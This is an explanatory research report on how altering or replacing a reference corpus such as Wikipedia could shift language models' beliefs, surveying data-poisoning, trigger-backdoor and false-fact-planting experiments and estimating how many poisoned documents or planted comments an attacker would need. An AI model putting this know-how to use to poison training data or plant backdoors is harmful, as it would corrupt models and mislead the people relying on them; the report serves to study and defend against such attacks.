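An owner who alters the source is harder to stop. The operator of Archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, is a recent example. Wikipedia's editors relied heavily on the site to preserve the pages they cite. In February 2026 they decided to abandon it because its operator had altered stored pages and used visitors' browsers to flood a blogger's site with traffic. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* describes the editors' shock that an archive meant to be neutral had been used in a personal feud.

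The operator of Archive Today could change everything in the archive, although the known alterations concerned a private quarrel. The archive was also hard to replace. Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to it on 400,000 pages, and Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* reports an estimate that 15% of them were irreplaceable. The case shows that the owner of a trusted reference source may quietly rewrite it, although this source was an archive rather than an encyclopedia.

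#### The editing community

Croatian Wikipedia is the clearest case of control over a whole edition. The Wikimedia Foundation concluded in a 2021 assessment that a group of administrators had de facto control of it from 2011 to 2020. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Foundation's description of them as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". They systematically produced articles containing what the assessment calls "overt historical revisionism", often in line with the views of the Croatian far right. The Foundation banned one of the administrators.

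Administrators can block other editors, delete pages and lock articles against changes, so a small group acting together can decide who takes part. Their power extended to the whole edition, which has about 220,000 articles, but they did not necessarily distort all of them. Historical revisionism has little place in an article on a chemical element and much more in one on the Second World War.

The capture lasted for years partly because outsiders had no effective way to end it. The assessment, as quoted in The Signpost (2021), refers to the "evident failure" of Wikimedia's process for settling disputes that affect its different projects. It also notes that closely related languages have separate Wikipedias, which is unusual and may have given dissatisfied editors somewhere else to go. A similar group would find English Wikipedia much harder to control because it has so many more editors,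 though the group might be able to control one subject area.

For a language model, the duration matters more than it does in the March incident. Any snapshot of Croatian Wikipedia from those nine years would contain whatever the group had written and kept in place by then, without any need for careful timing. At least one well-known model, Google's multilingual BERT, used text from this period. Google released it in 2018 and trained it entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias, including the Croatian one. The distorted articles entered its training data as Wikipedia text, though this does not establish that they changed the model's output.

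#### The law

A government can compel a publisher to remove or change text if it has power over the publisher's offices, staff or access to readers. A law banning one topic might affect a few hundred articles, whereas a broad law against "disturbing public order" could affect any article that officials dislike. State-approved encyclopedias such as Ruwiki are the most complete result of this pressure.

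Wikipedia has been harder to compel because its publisher, the Wikimedia Foundation, is in the United States. In February 2026 Indonesia ordered internet providers to block the site that Wikimedia users log in through, after the Foundation did not register under a national law. Smallbones and other writers for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper explain that registering would have placed the Foundation under rules that let the authorities demand the removal of "prohibited content". People in Indonesia could still read Wikipedia and edit it without an account.

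The order stopped people from creating accounts, and established editors were set to lose access as their logins expired, but it changed no articles directly. If a block like this lasted, it could weaken the community that maintains an edition and make it easier for a smaller group to take control. A government could therefore affect the text without ordering anyone to rewrite it.

#### The developer's own data

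A developer can replace a source in its own files without anyone else's cooperation. It might do so because it prefers another encyclopedia's politics, wants to comply with local law, or finds a different edition cheaper to license. The change would affect only its own models at first, but it could spread if the developer released the altered corpus, or text generated from it, for others to train on.

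This is the easiest of the five routes for people with access, and it would be the hardest for outsiders to detect. Critics could read and dispute Croatian Wikipedia's articles throughout the capture because they were public, but outsiders can't inspect a private training file. An employee with permission to change the file could also make the substitution without the company's knowledge, and then even an honest account of the training data would name the wrong edition.

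## Training experiments: a few poisoned documents compared with many consistent ones

The effect of altered training text depends on how often an altered claim appears and how much of the other text contradicts it. Researchers have partly tested this by planting triggers, one-sided opinions and detailed false facts, in amounts from tens of thousands to tens of millions of tokens. Nobody seems to have tested replacing a whole encyclopedia.

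### 250 documents and a trigger

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested fixed numbers of documents instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

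They scored the attack by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, so less than a twentieth of the share had much the same effect.

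The team also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and much less on their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned samples.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly changes with scale, partly because adding billions of tokens of clean text makes them a smaller share of the corpus but leaves them the only documents with the trigger. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

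A well-covered fact is different because clean text contradicts the false version. If an attacker plants 250 documents that name Sydney as Australia's capital, and 100,000 others name Canberra, the false ones are about 0.25% of the documents that answer the question. A larger corpus would probably contain more pages that name Canberra, which would lower that share. The experiments therefore do not show that 250 documents can change a model's answer about such a fact. That many documents might be enough for an obscure fact that only a handful of other pages mention, but Souly and colleagues did not test factual claims.

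### Opinions and false comparisons without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2025, first released in 2024). Three of their four attacks used a trigger. The fourth planted conversations in which an assistant always favoured one member of a pair. Fifty pairs were rival products. The other 50 were factual comparisons in which the assistant gave the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

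The researchers wrote 50 versions of each question, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing. They counted the attack as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. After further training had turned the models into assistants, the poisoned ones still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows the increases only in a chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the attack changed the preferred answer in a minority of cases.

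The false comparisons had some effect even though ordinary text must contradict many of them. But the attack used 100 million poisoned tokens. If the researchers divided these evenly among the 100 comparisons, each one received about a million tokens, as much as 1,800 average Wikipedia articles. No altered encyclopedia would contain that much text about the relative heights of two mountains. The paper also reports an attack that worked with only 0.001% of the data poisoned, but that attack made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger and did not teach it a false belief.

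Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone. They took Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an outsider could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier OLMo mixture, which gave about 0.27%. The calculation no longer works for the newer Olmo 3, because replacing every Wikipedia article in its pretraining data would alter only 0.04% of the tokens, less than half the amount in the experiment.

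Graf and colleagues tested smaller shares, from 0.001% to 0.1%, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each poisoned model's training data included planted text about one pair of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the researchers measured how often the model preferred completions that favoured the attacker's choice. They trained the models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant 20 times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. This table lists results for those two models in order of the approximate amount of planted text, calculated by multiplying each share by the length of the run. The shifts are changes in preference relative to clean models of the same size, averaged over three pairs of companies.

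| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of training tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
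| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

After pretraining, the shift follows the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the training data. About 5 million tokens shifted the largest model as much as about half that amount shifted the smallest, although their share of the training data was a tenth as large. The effect levelled off at around 20 points, so adding text beyond a few million tokens achieved little.

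This resembles the result for triggers, perhaps for a similar reason. Ordinary web text contains little about whether Boeing or Airbus makes better cargo planes, and the opinions it does contain are mixed. Clean models chose the attacker's favourite 52–55% of the time, close to chance. Because so little text contradicts the planted opinion, a longer training run does little to dilute it. An altered account of a dispute that already divides the web might work in the same way, but an altered date that thousands of pages contradict probably would not.

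Assistant training removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. When the researchers removed labels such as "Q:" and "A:" from the planted text, the largest model kept no measurable effect. Encyclopedia articles also lack these labels, though developers now turn many of them into questions and answers.

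These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that assistants of up to 7 billion parameters were still biased. The amount of planted text cannot explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on up to 52 million tokens about a single pair. The two teams used different data for assistant training, which may have mattered, but neither tested this.

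Such text must also get into the corpus. The estimate that 0.13% of web pages could carry a planted comment into training data accounts for three filters in its final step. Rules against spam, repetition and unsuitable length kept 28.8% of the pages with comments, an English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker visited only pages with comment sections, the success rate would be about 4%, and roughly 6,300 comments would be enough, provided the sites accepted them and the crawler came back. The test comments were only about 50 tokens each. Planting the 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model by 11.2 points would take over 10,000 surviving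 comments, which means posting more than 260,000 at the 4% rate. Someone who controls an encyclopedia could place the same amount of text by rewriting about 1,000 articles.

### Contradiction and consistency

The experiments so far varied the amount of planted text without controlling how much clean text contradicted it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) controlled this balance in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the atomic number of gold, and set the share of false statements in each run.

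When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer only 5–9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27–33%. At 90% or more, including when every statement was false, it exceeded 55% and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. The other answers were either correct or matched neither version.

This suggests measuring a substituted encyclopedia's share of the texts that discuss a particular claim, rather than its share of all tokens. If 90% of the passages about an event come from news sites and books that keep the original account, the altered edition corresponds to the 10% condition. If nearly all of them come from the encyclopedia, its mirrors and datasets generated from it, its account is the majority one. The comparison is rough because the experiment's training text contained only these 52 facts, while a real mixture would spread them among billions of unrelated documents.

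In this experiment, well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones when the training documents contradicted both equally. Well-known facts would still be harder to change in a real corpus, because many other pages state them.

A second influence is whether the false statements agree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this with small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of data the errors were random, and in another the same false rule produced every error of a given type. Krestnikov then measured the correct answer's share of the probability:

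P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false)),

where the sum covers every false answer the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, at 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, so it favoured correct solutions even though false ones were equally common. With one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth. Most of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the competing answers had equal length.

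An encyclopedia altered by many careless people might therefore do less damage than one altered to a plan. If one article dates a battle to 1912 and another to 1915, the errors don't reinforce each other, and a model may still favor the true date. It may lose that preference if every article gives 1912. Historical dates are not mathematical rules, however, and Krestnikov does not claim to know why consistency matters. Two experiments meant to show that models prefer whatever is easiest to compress did not support the idea, and the truth still scored higher, at 55.6%, than one consistent false rule.

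### How often a fact must appear

A model can't learn an altered claim if it learns nothing from the passages that contain it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that how much a model learns from a source can drop abruptly when the source falls below a certain share of the training mixture. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, remembered almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less. At 40%, it remembered about 80% of the details.

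Longer training did not help much below the threshold. In one extended run of a 70-million-parameter model, with biographies at 20% of the mixture, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

They explain this by assuming that the model has limited capacity to divide between sources. Suppose that a dense source makes up a share *r* of the mixture, and that each of its facts appears with frequency *p* within the source. Storing one more unit of information about these facts lowers the model's average prediction error by *rp*. If the error on web text falls with capacity *M* as *A*/*M*^α, where *A* and α are constants, using the same capacity for web text instead would lower the average error by (1 − *r*)α*A*/*M*^(α+1). A model that minimises its total error will store the facts only when *rp* is larger.

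For a small source, this gives a threshold share of

*r*\* ∝ 1/(*p* *M*^(α+1)).

The same condition applies to a single fact, whose frequency in the whole mixture must exceed a value proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), so larger models can learn rarer facts. The measured exponent was 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted 1.283. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

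Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues asked models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families about 14,000 facts, and used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of how often each fact appears online. Larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity needed fell roughly as a power of model size.

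The researchers also ran a test with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. They added ten paraphrases of each biography and further trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture in which this text made up 10%. Removing half of the people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, because the remaining biographies came up twice as often. Adding compact records of each person's name, birth date and occupation, with a total length 30% that of the original text, increased the number of facts learned about 20-fold.

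Replacing Wikipedia could therefore have little effect on the most obscure facts, which may be too rare for a model to learn in either version, or on famous facts, which many other pages also state. The facts most at risk are probably those in between, which appear often enough to learn but mainly in Wikipedia and texts derived from it. Turning articles into questions and answers would enable a model to learn more facts, including altered ones.

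The 30–40% threshold does not apply to Wikipedia in a large model, because it depends on model size and on how often each fact recurs. Gu and colleagues also caution that Wikipedia mixes simple facts with harder material, so a whole encyclopedia may not have one sharp threshold. They expect the effect to hold for individual facts.

### Planting detailed false facts

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have developed a method that resembles replacing a corpus on a small scale, for a single subject. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, have a language model generate thousands of varied documents consistent with that description, and train an existing model on those documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. For each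 fact, they mixed 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers tested in three ways whether the model would merely repeat a planted claim or use it as it uses other knowledge. First, they checked whether the claim carried over to other tasks by posing problems that depended on it without mentioning it. After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they checked whether the claim withstood pressure by telling the model that it had just learned something false, or by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to see whether the model represented the planted claim as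 it represented true statements.

The planted facts often passed all of these tests. The models applied them in unrelated tasks, defended them in debate, and did not abandon them when given more time to reason. The same claim was much less durable when it was put in the model's instructions, and the model often abandoned it when challenged.

The researchers sorted the planted facts into four groups: events after the model's training data ended, invented but believable events from before that date, subtle technical errors, and plainly false claims such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Claims in the last group, which contradict basic knowledge, were the hardest to plant firmly. A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test with a smaller model, probes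 distinguished most planted facts from true ones but missed all of the events from after the training data ended and three of the five invented earlier events.

The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training was a good predictor of whether that answer would take hold, with more probable answers taking hold more easily. This makes an altered encyclopedia more worrying, because its editors would have little reason to falsify basic physics. Political rewriting usually concerns who started a war or how many people died in it, and many readers would find either version believable.

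Slocum and colleagues also examined which features of the documents mattered. They started with a poor set that contradicted the intended story in places, stated it vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. Then they had another model repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the story and state it more directly each helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

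The results were about the same whether the researchers attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, although this edit also made the documents more generic. Earlier research had suggested that models can learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable, so apparent authority may matter in other settings. The experiments still suggest that the effect of an altered encyclopedia would depend more on its articles agreeing with each other than on the name "Wikipedia".

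Simple paraphrases of the original description were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but training on many different kinds of document made it apply the claim more widely. An encyclopedia offers some of this variety, because one event can appear in biographies, city histories and lists of battles. Its articles share a single style, though, so a set of generated news reports, textbooks and conversations would be more varied.

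Planting facts usually began to work at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For believable facts, repeating a much smaller set of distinct documents also worked. But for one implausible claim, using only 2,000 distinct documents with the same total amount of training lowered the success rate from 80% to 50%.

This kind of training can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 copies of a smaller model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The copies became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change measurably, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage. The damage may come from training on such narrow data, and training on an encyclopedia of mostly accurate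 articles might not cause it.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that pretrains a modern language model once with an original reference corpus and once with an altered one, holding everything else constant. Krestnikov's Wikipedia test uses the closest data, a set of 20,000 paragraphs. One set of alterations swaps names consistently, so every "France" becomes "Japan" and every "Paris" becomes "Tokyo". But the models train on equal amounts of original and altered text, whereas corpus substitution would remove the original.

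Some researchers have added or removed the evidence for individual facts. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents about a fact during pretraining generally, but not always, helped a model learn it, and removing them generally, but not always, hindered it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examines how knowledge passes from English to Persian. In its experiments, removing the Persian evidence for a fact lowered accuracy, but removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference, so the loss came from the missing evidence rather than from having less training text.

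That study also suggests that deleting a few sentences may not erase a fact. The researchers suspect that models connect a subject with a fact across sentences in a document. Their most thorough intervention removed every Persian mention of the subject. A censor who deletes one article about a person but leaves the name in dozens of others may miss much of the evidence.

A direct experiment would need a model trained on each edition of the encyclopedia, and a third trained on neither to show how much a model learns from the encyclopedia. Researchers would have to sort the altered claims by how many other documents state the original version, and repeat the runs with different random seeds to separate small effects from chance.

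Compute does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for small models. Graf and colleagues trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours on four servers. Scale is a harder problem. If Wikipedia had the same share of such a 52-billion-token run as it had in Olmo 3, there would be room for only about 22 million tokens of it, or one article in 170. If the run instead used as much of Wikipedia as Olmo 3 did, Wikipedia would make up almost 5% of the mixture, more than 100 times its share in Olmo 3. A small model might also miss an effect that a larger one would show, because facts can appear too rarely for the small model to learn them.

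Until someone runs the comparison, the existing experiments are a better guide to some forms of substitution than others. An average Wikipedia article supplied fewer than 400 tokens to Olmo 3's main run, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed a million or more to plant each fact. Their results are therefore weak evidence about an encyclopedia that a developer includes once and never rewrites. They are more relevant to SYNTH, the generated dataset used for Soofi S, because it contains about 2 million training tokens for each source article. The match is still imperfect, because Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model on one subject at a time, while Soofi S was trained on SYNTH along with trillions of other tokens, some of which would have contradicted any altered claim.

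## Training experiments: whether models learn which sources to trust

An encyclopedia that replaces Wikipedia in a training mixture would usually keep Wikipedia's layout and style, and perhaps its name. If models learn that text with these features tends to be accurate, they might absorb an altered claim more readily from the replacement than from an unfamiliar website that repeats it equally often. Researchers have produced an effect of this kind, but it was small and the data was artificial.

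### Tags that mark reliable and unreliable statements

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some documents contained a question and answer about an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Others contained definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, for example one linking xyz to Cleopatra.

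The tags were two random six-character strings, each standing for a source. Definitions with the reliable tag always gave a name that fitted the answers in the other documents, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers about abc described somebody else. Because the strings were random, the model could learn which source was reliable only by connecting the definitions with the answers.

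The researchers then trained the model on a fresh set of definitions, with new people, new aliases and no questions. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had. Treating the tags differently brought no benefit in this stage, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Yet it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had used the reliable tag. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and show its size only in charts, averaged over 20 runs.

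A selectively altered encyclopedia would be right most of the time. The researchers tested a similar case by making the tags less consistent indicators of truth. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though other training documents contradicted those false definitions. The accuracy of most articles in an encyclopedia could therefore make a model more likely to absorb false claims from the rewritten ones.

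Another result casts doubt on the size of that advantage. The researchers marked some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and it did not recur when they merged the two training stages. Still, the model may have mainly learned to discount the bad source, in which case an altered encyclopedia would have an advantage over websites with a poor record but little or none over unknown ones.

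The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2, in larger GPT-Neo models and in a small image classifier, but results for T5, which has a different architecture, were hard to interpret. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also point to a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in which models answered questions about useful documents better when a fixed string preceded those documents. In that experiment, documents counted as useful because their subject came up often, not because they agreed with other documents.

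Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested two explanations. One concerns gradients, the directions in which each document pushes the model's parameters during training. If a definition and the questions about its alias push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, this alignment, measured by the angle between gradients, was closer for new definitions with the reliable tag. Training on more documents per update, which should weaken the alignment, also weakened the effect. But it also made the model worse overall, so the test was inconclusive.

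The other explanation is that the model stores statements from the two sources separately and draws mainly on the reliable store when it answers. To check this, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity. In the standard setup, the probes could not identify which tag had defined an alias, so the model probably does not look up a fact's source before using it. If so, a model later told that its encyclopedia was false might be unable to identify, and therefore discount, the claims it learned there.

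### Web addresses in front of documents

Developers usually remove a document's source before training, leaving only its content and style as clues. Several teams have tried adding it back. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training reached 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

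Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving with full web addresses. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses finished at 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training, but without examples the scores were almost equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. They also tried the method of Gao and colleagues and found no gain, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

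Gao and colleagues suggest that addresses help because the model may learn to favour documents from useful sources, in effect adjusting its own training mixture. Alternatively, the addresses may help it group the text without learning which groups are better. When they replaced each website's name with a random string, the same one for every page from that site, the average score stayed at 56.7%.

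This test shows that the model did not need to recognise the name "Wikipedia" to benefit. The result is consistent with both hypotheses, because a model can learn that a random label marks useful text, just as Pythia learned that a random tag marked true definitions. Labels that described each document's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%. That fits the grouping explanation somewhat better, since a document's topic is weak evidence of its reliability.

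*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, tested the parts of the address separately. Training with the full address gave an average of 47.7%, the website's name alone 47.2%, and the part that identifies the page 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. The page part often summarises what follows, so a model can predict some of the text by copying from it. Detailed quality scores also helped, at 47.3%, but the same scores rounded to whole numbers did not. Even five blank tokens, identical in every document, raised the average to 47.1%, so part of the benefit may not come from knowing the source. The researchers say they still don't clearly understand why such labels work.

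All these differences are about a percentage point or less, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. More importantly, they tested general ability and did not check whether a model is more likely to adopt a false statement that appears under a respected address, which is what matters for corpus substitution.

The addresses did influence the models' output in another way. When Gao and colleagues put the name of a trivia site before questions from a commonsense test, their model scored 60.9%. It scored 54.7% with no name and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Training had linked each address to the kind of text found there. If a developer trained a model this way on an altered Wikipedia, starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address would probably make the model more likely to repeat the altered account.

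### Conflicting sources inside a prompt

A model can also favour a source while reading a prompt, without any change to its parameters. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or thing, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to a different invented source and asked the model to choose between the two versions. To isolate the effect of the source, they subtracted the probability the model gave to an answer when neither table named one:

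source preference = P(answer, with sources) − P(answer, without sources).

They repeated this for 7,440 pairs of tables, in both orders. The combined ranking put government bodies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The sources did not include encyclopedias, so the experiment does not directly measure trust in Wikipedia.

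Repetition overturned this ranking. When two identical tables from different social media users contradicted one from a government body, every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice had almost the same effect, a shift of 30.0 points. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the models still favored the government's table, and the average shift was only 6.2 points. So the models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

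Instructing models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then fine-tuned one small model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and added an instruction about credibility. When a government source contradicted an unattributed claim, the combination cut the effect of repetition by 79% and preserved 73% of the model's original preference for the government source.

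The results apply most directly to retrieval-augmented generation, where a system may retrieve both an altered encyclopedia article and a news report that contradicts it. At most, they show that models have learned to associate kinds of source with credibility, which Schuster and colleagues attribute to human judgments in the training text. The results do not show that models learn more from official sources during pretraining. The experiments also used artificially neat tables of invented, equally plausible facts, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

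### Why respected names may add little to planted facts

Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims did about as well under an invented institution's name as under a famous one. This seems to conflict with the experiments on tags, but both findings could be correct if models mostly learn to discount bad sources, as the result with the unfamiliar tag weakly suggests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a source that was always right with one that was always wrong, whereas an invented institution has no record of error for a model to learn from.

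The amount of text may also matter. Pythia was trained on one short definition for each new alias, repeated ten times, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each planted fact. That much repetition might hide any extra weight a respected name carries. An encyclopedia article that appears once or twice in the training data is closer to the Pythia case, so its source may matter more.

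The form of the label could also explain the difference. The tags always appeared in the same position and perfectly predicted accuracy, unlike an institution's name in the middle of a news report. Even with tags, the effect disappeared on direct questions about an alias when the definition gave the person's name before the alias. Wikipedia's regular layout resembles a tag more than a passing mention of an institution does, but it is unknown whether it has the same effect as a tag.

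To settle this, researchers could train models on the same altered claims in Wikipedia's format and in an obscure website's format, repeating each version only a few times. Until then, the safest assumption is that an altered encyclopedia's reputation makes models at most slightly more likely to believe its claims.

### Source influence and the substitution effect

Whatever its reputation adds, a source also contributes text, and removing that text can have a different effect from replacing it. In the strict sense, source influence covers only removal, and the effect of a replacement is the substitution effect. Let *f* be a model's average result on some test after training on the data in brackets, *D* the rest of the training data, *S* the original source and *S*′ its replacement. Then

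source influence = *f*(*D* + *S*) − *f*(*D*)

substitution effect = *f*(*D* + *S*′) − *f*(*D* + *S*).

Suppose a model gives the original date of a battle 70% of the time when trained without any encyclopedia, 80% of the time when trained with the original, and 50% of the time when trained with an altered edition. The original's source influence is 10 percentage points, but the substitution effect is −30 points. An experiment that only removed the encyclopedia would miss most of the potential damage, because replacing it also adds evidence for the wrong date.

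On a broad test of knowledge, the reverse is likely. Removing an encyclopedia takes away its facts on every subject, while an edition that rewrites 1% of the articles keeps the other 99%. The substitution effect of that edition could be close to zero on average but large on the rewritten subjects. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat removing data, changing its weight and replacing it as separate questions, and warn against using an estimate of one to answer another.

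### What happens when researchers remove a source

In the best-known removal experiment, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained nine 1.5-billion-parameter models, each without a different kind. They then fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and tested it on 27 other sets. The table gives some of their results as changes in score relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

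| Source removed | Share of the data | Wikipedia questions | Web questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −2.7 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −0.3 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia barely changed the overall average, and even on questions drawn from Wikipedia, performance fell less than it did when the researchers removed books or Common Crawl. They suggest that large, varied sources cover enough topics to make up for the loss of a specialised one. The same overlap would limit the damage from replacing a corpus.

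But the figures are noisy, since Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. Removing legal texts hurt the Wikipedia scores twice as much as removing Wikipedia, which is hard to explain except by chance. All nine removals lowered the score on web questions by at least 2.5, so the model trained on everything may have done unusually well on them by chance. Many of the tests also supply a passage that contains the answer, so they test reading more than memory and would be of little use for checking whether a model had learned an altered birthplace.

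Tests of factual recall can show larger losses. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained on full and filtered data. On the Wikipedia subset of BEAR, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy was 11.6% with the full data and 4.8% with the filtered data. Accuracy can understate the effect, because a model may prefer the correct answer less strongly after filtering but still be scored as correct.

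*Rewriting History* found that replacing passages that shared keywords with a question generally affected the answer more than replacing the same number of passages chosen by a neural search system. A researcher who removes the wrong passages could therefore mistakenly conclude that a model hardly depends on a source.

In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried to make a finished model forget a source, because retraining is expensive. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict the unwanted text less well, and retrained it on other text whenever its general performance slipped. In a trial run on Wikipedia's mathematics articles, the model's perplexity on those articles rose from 5.6 to 28.1. It also rose from 5.5 to 10.6 for physics, but only from 5.4 to 6.1 for history. When the team compared whole sources, Wikipedia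 mattered most for handling several languages and long texts.

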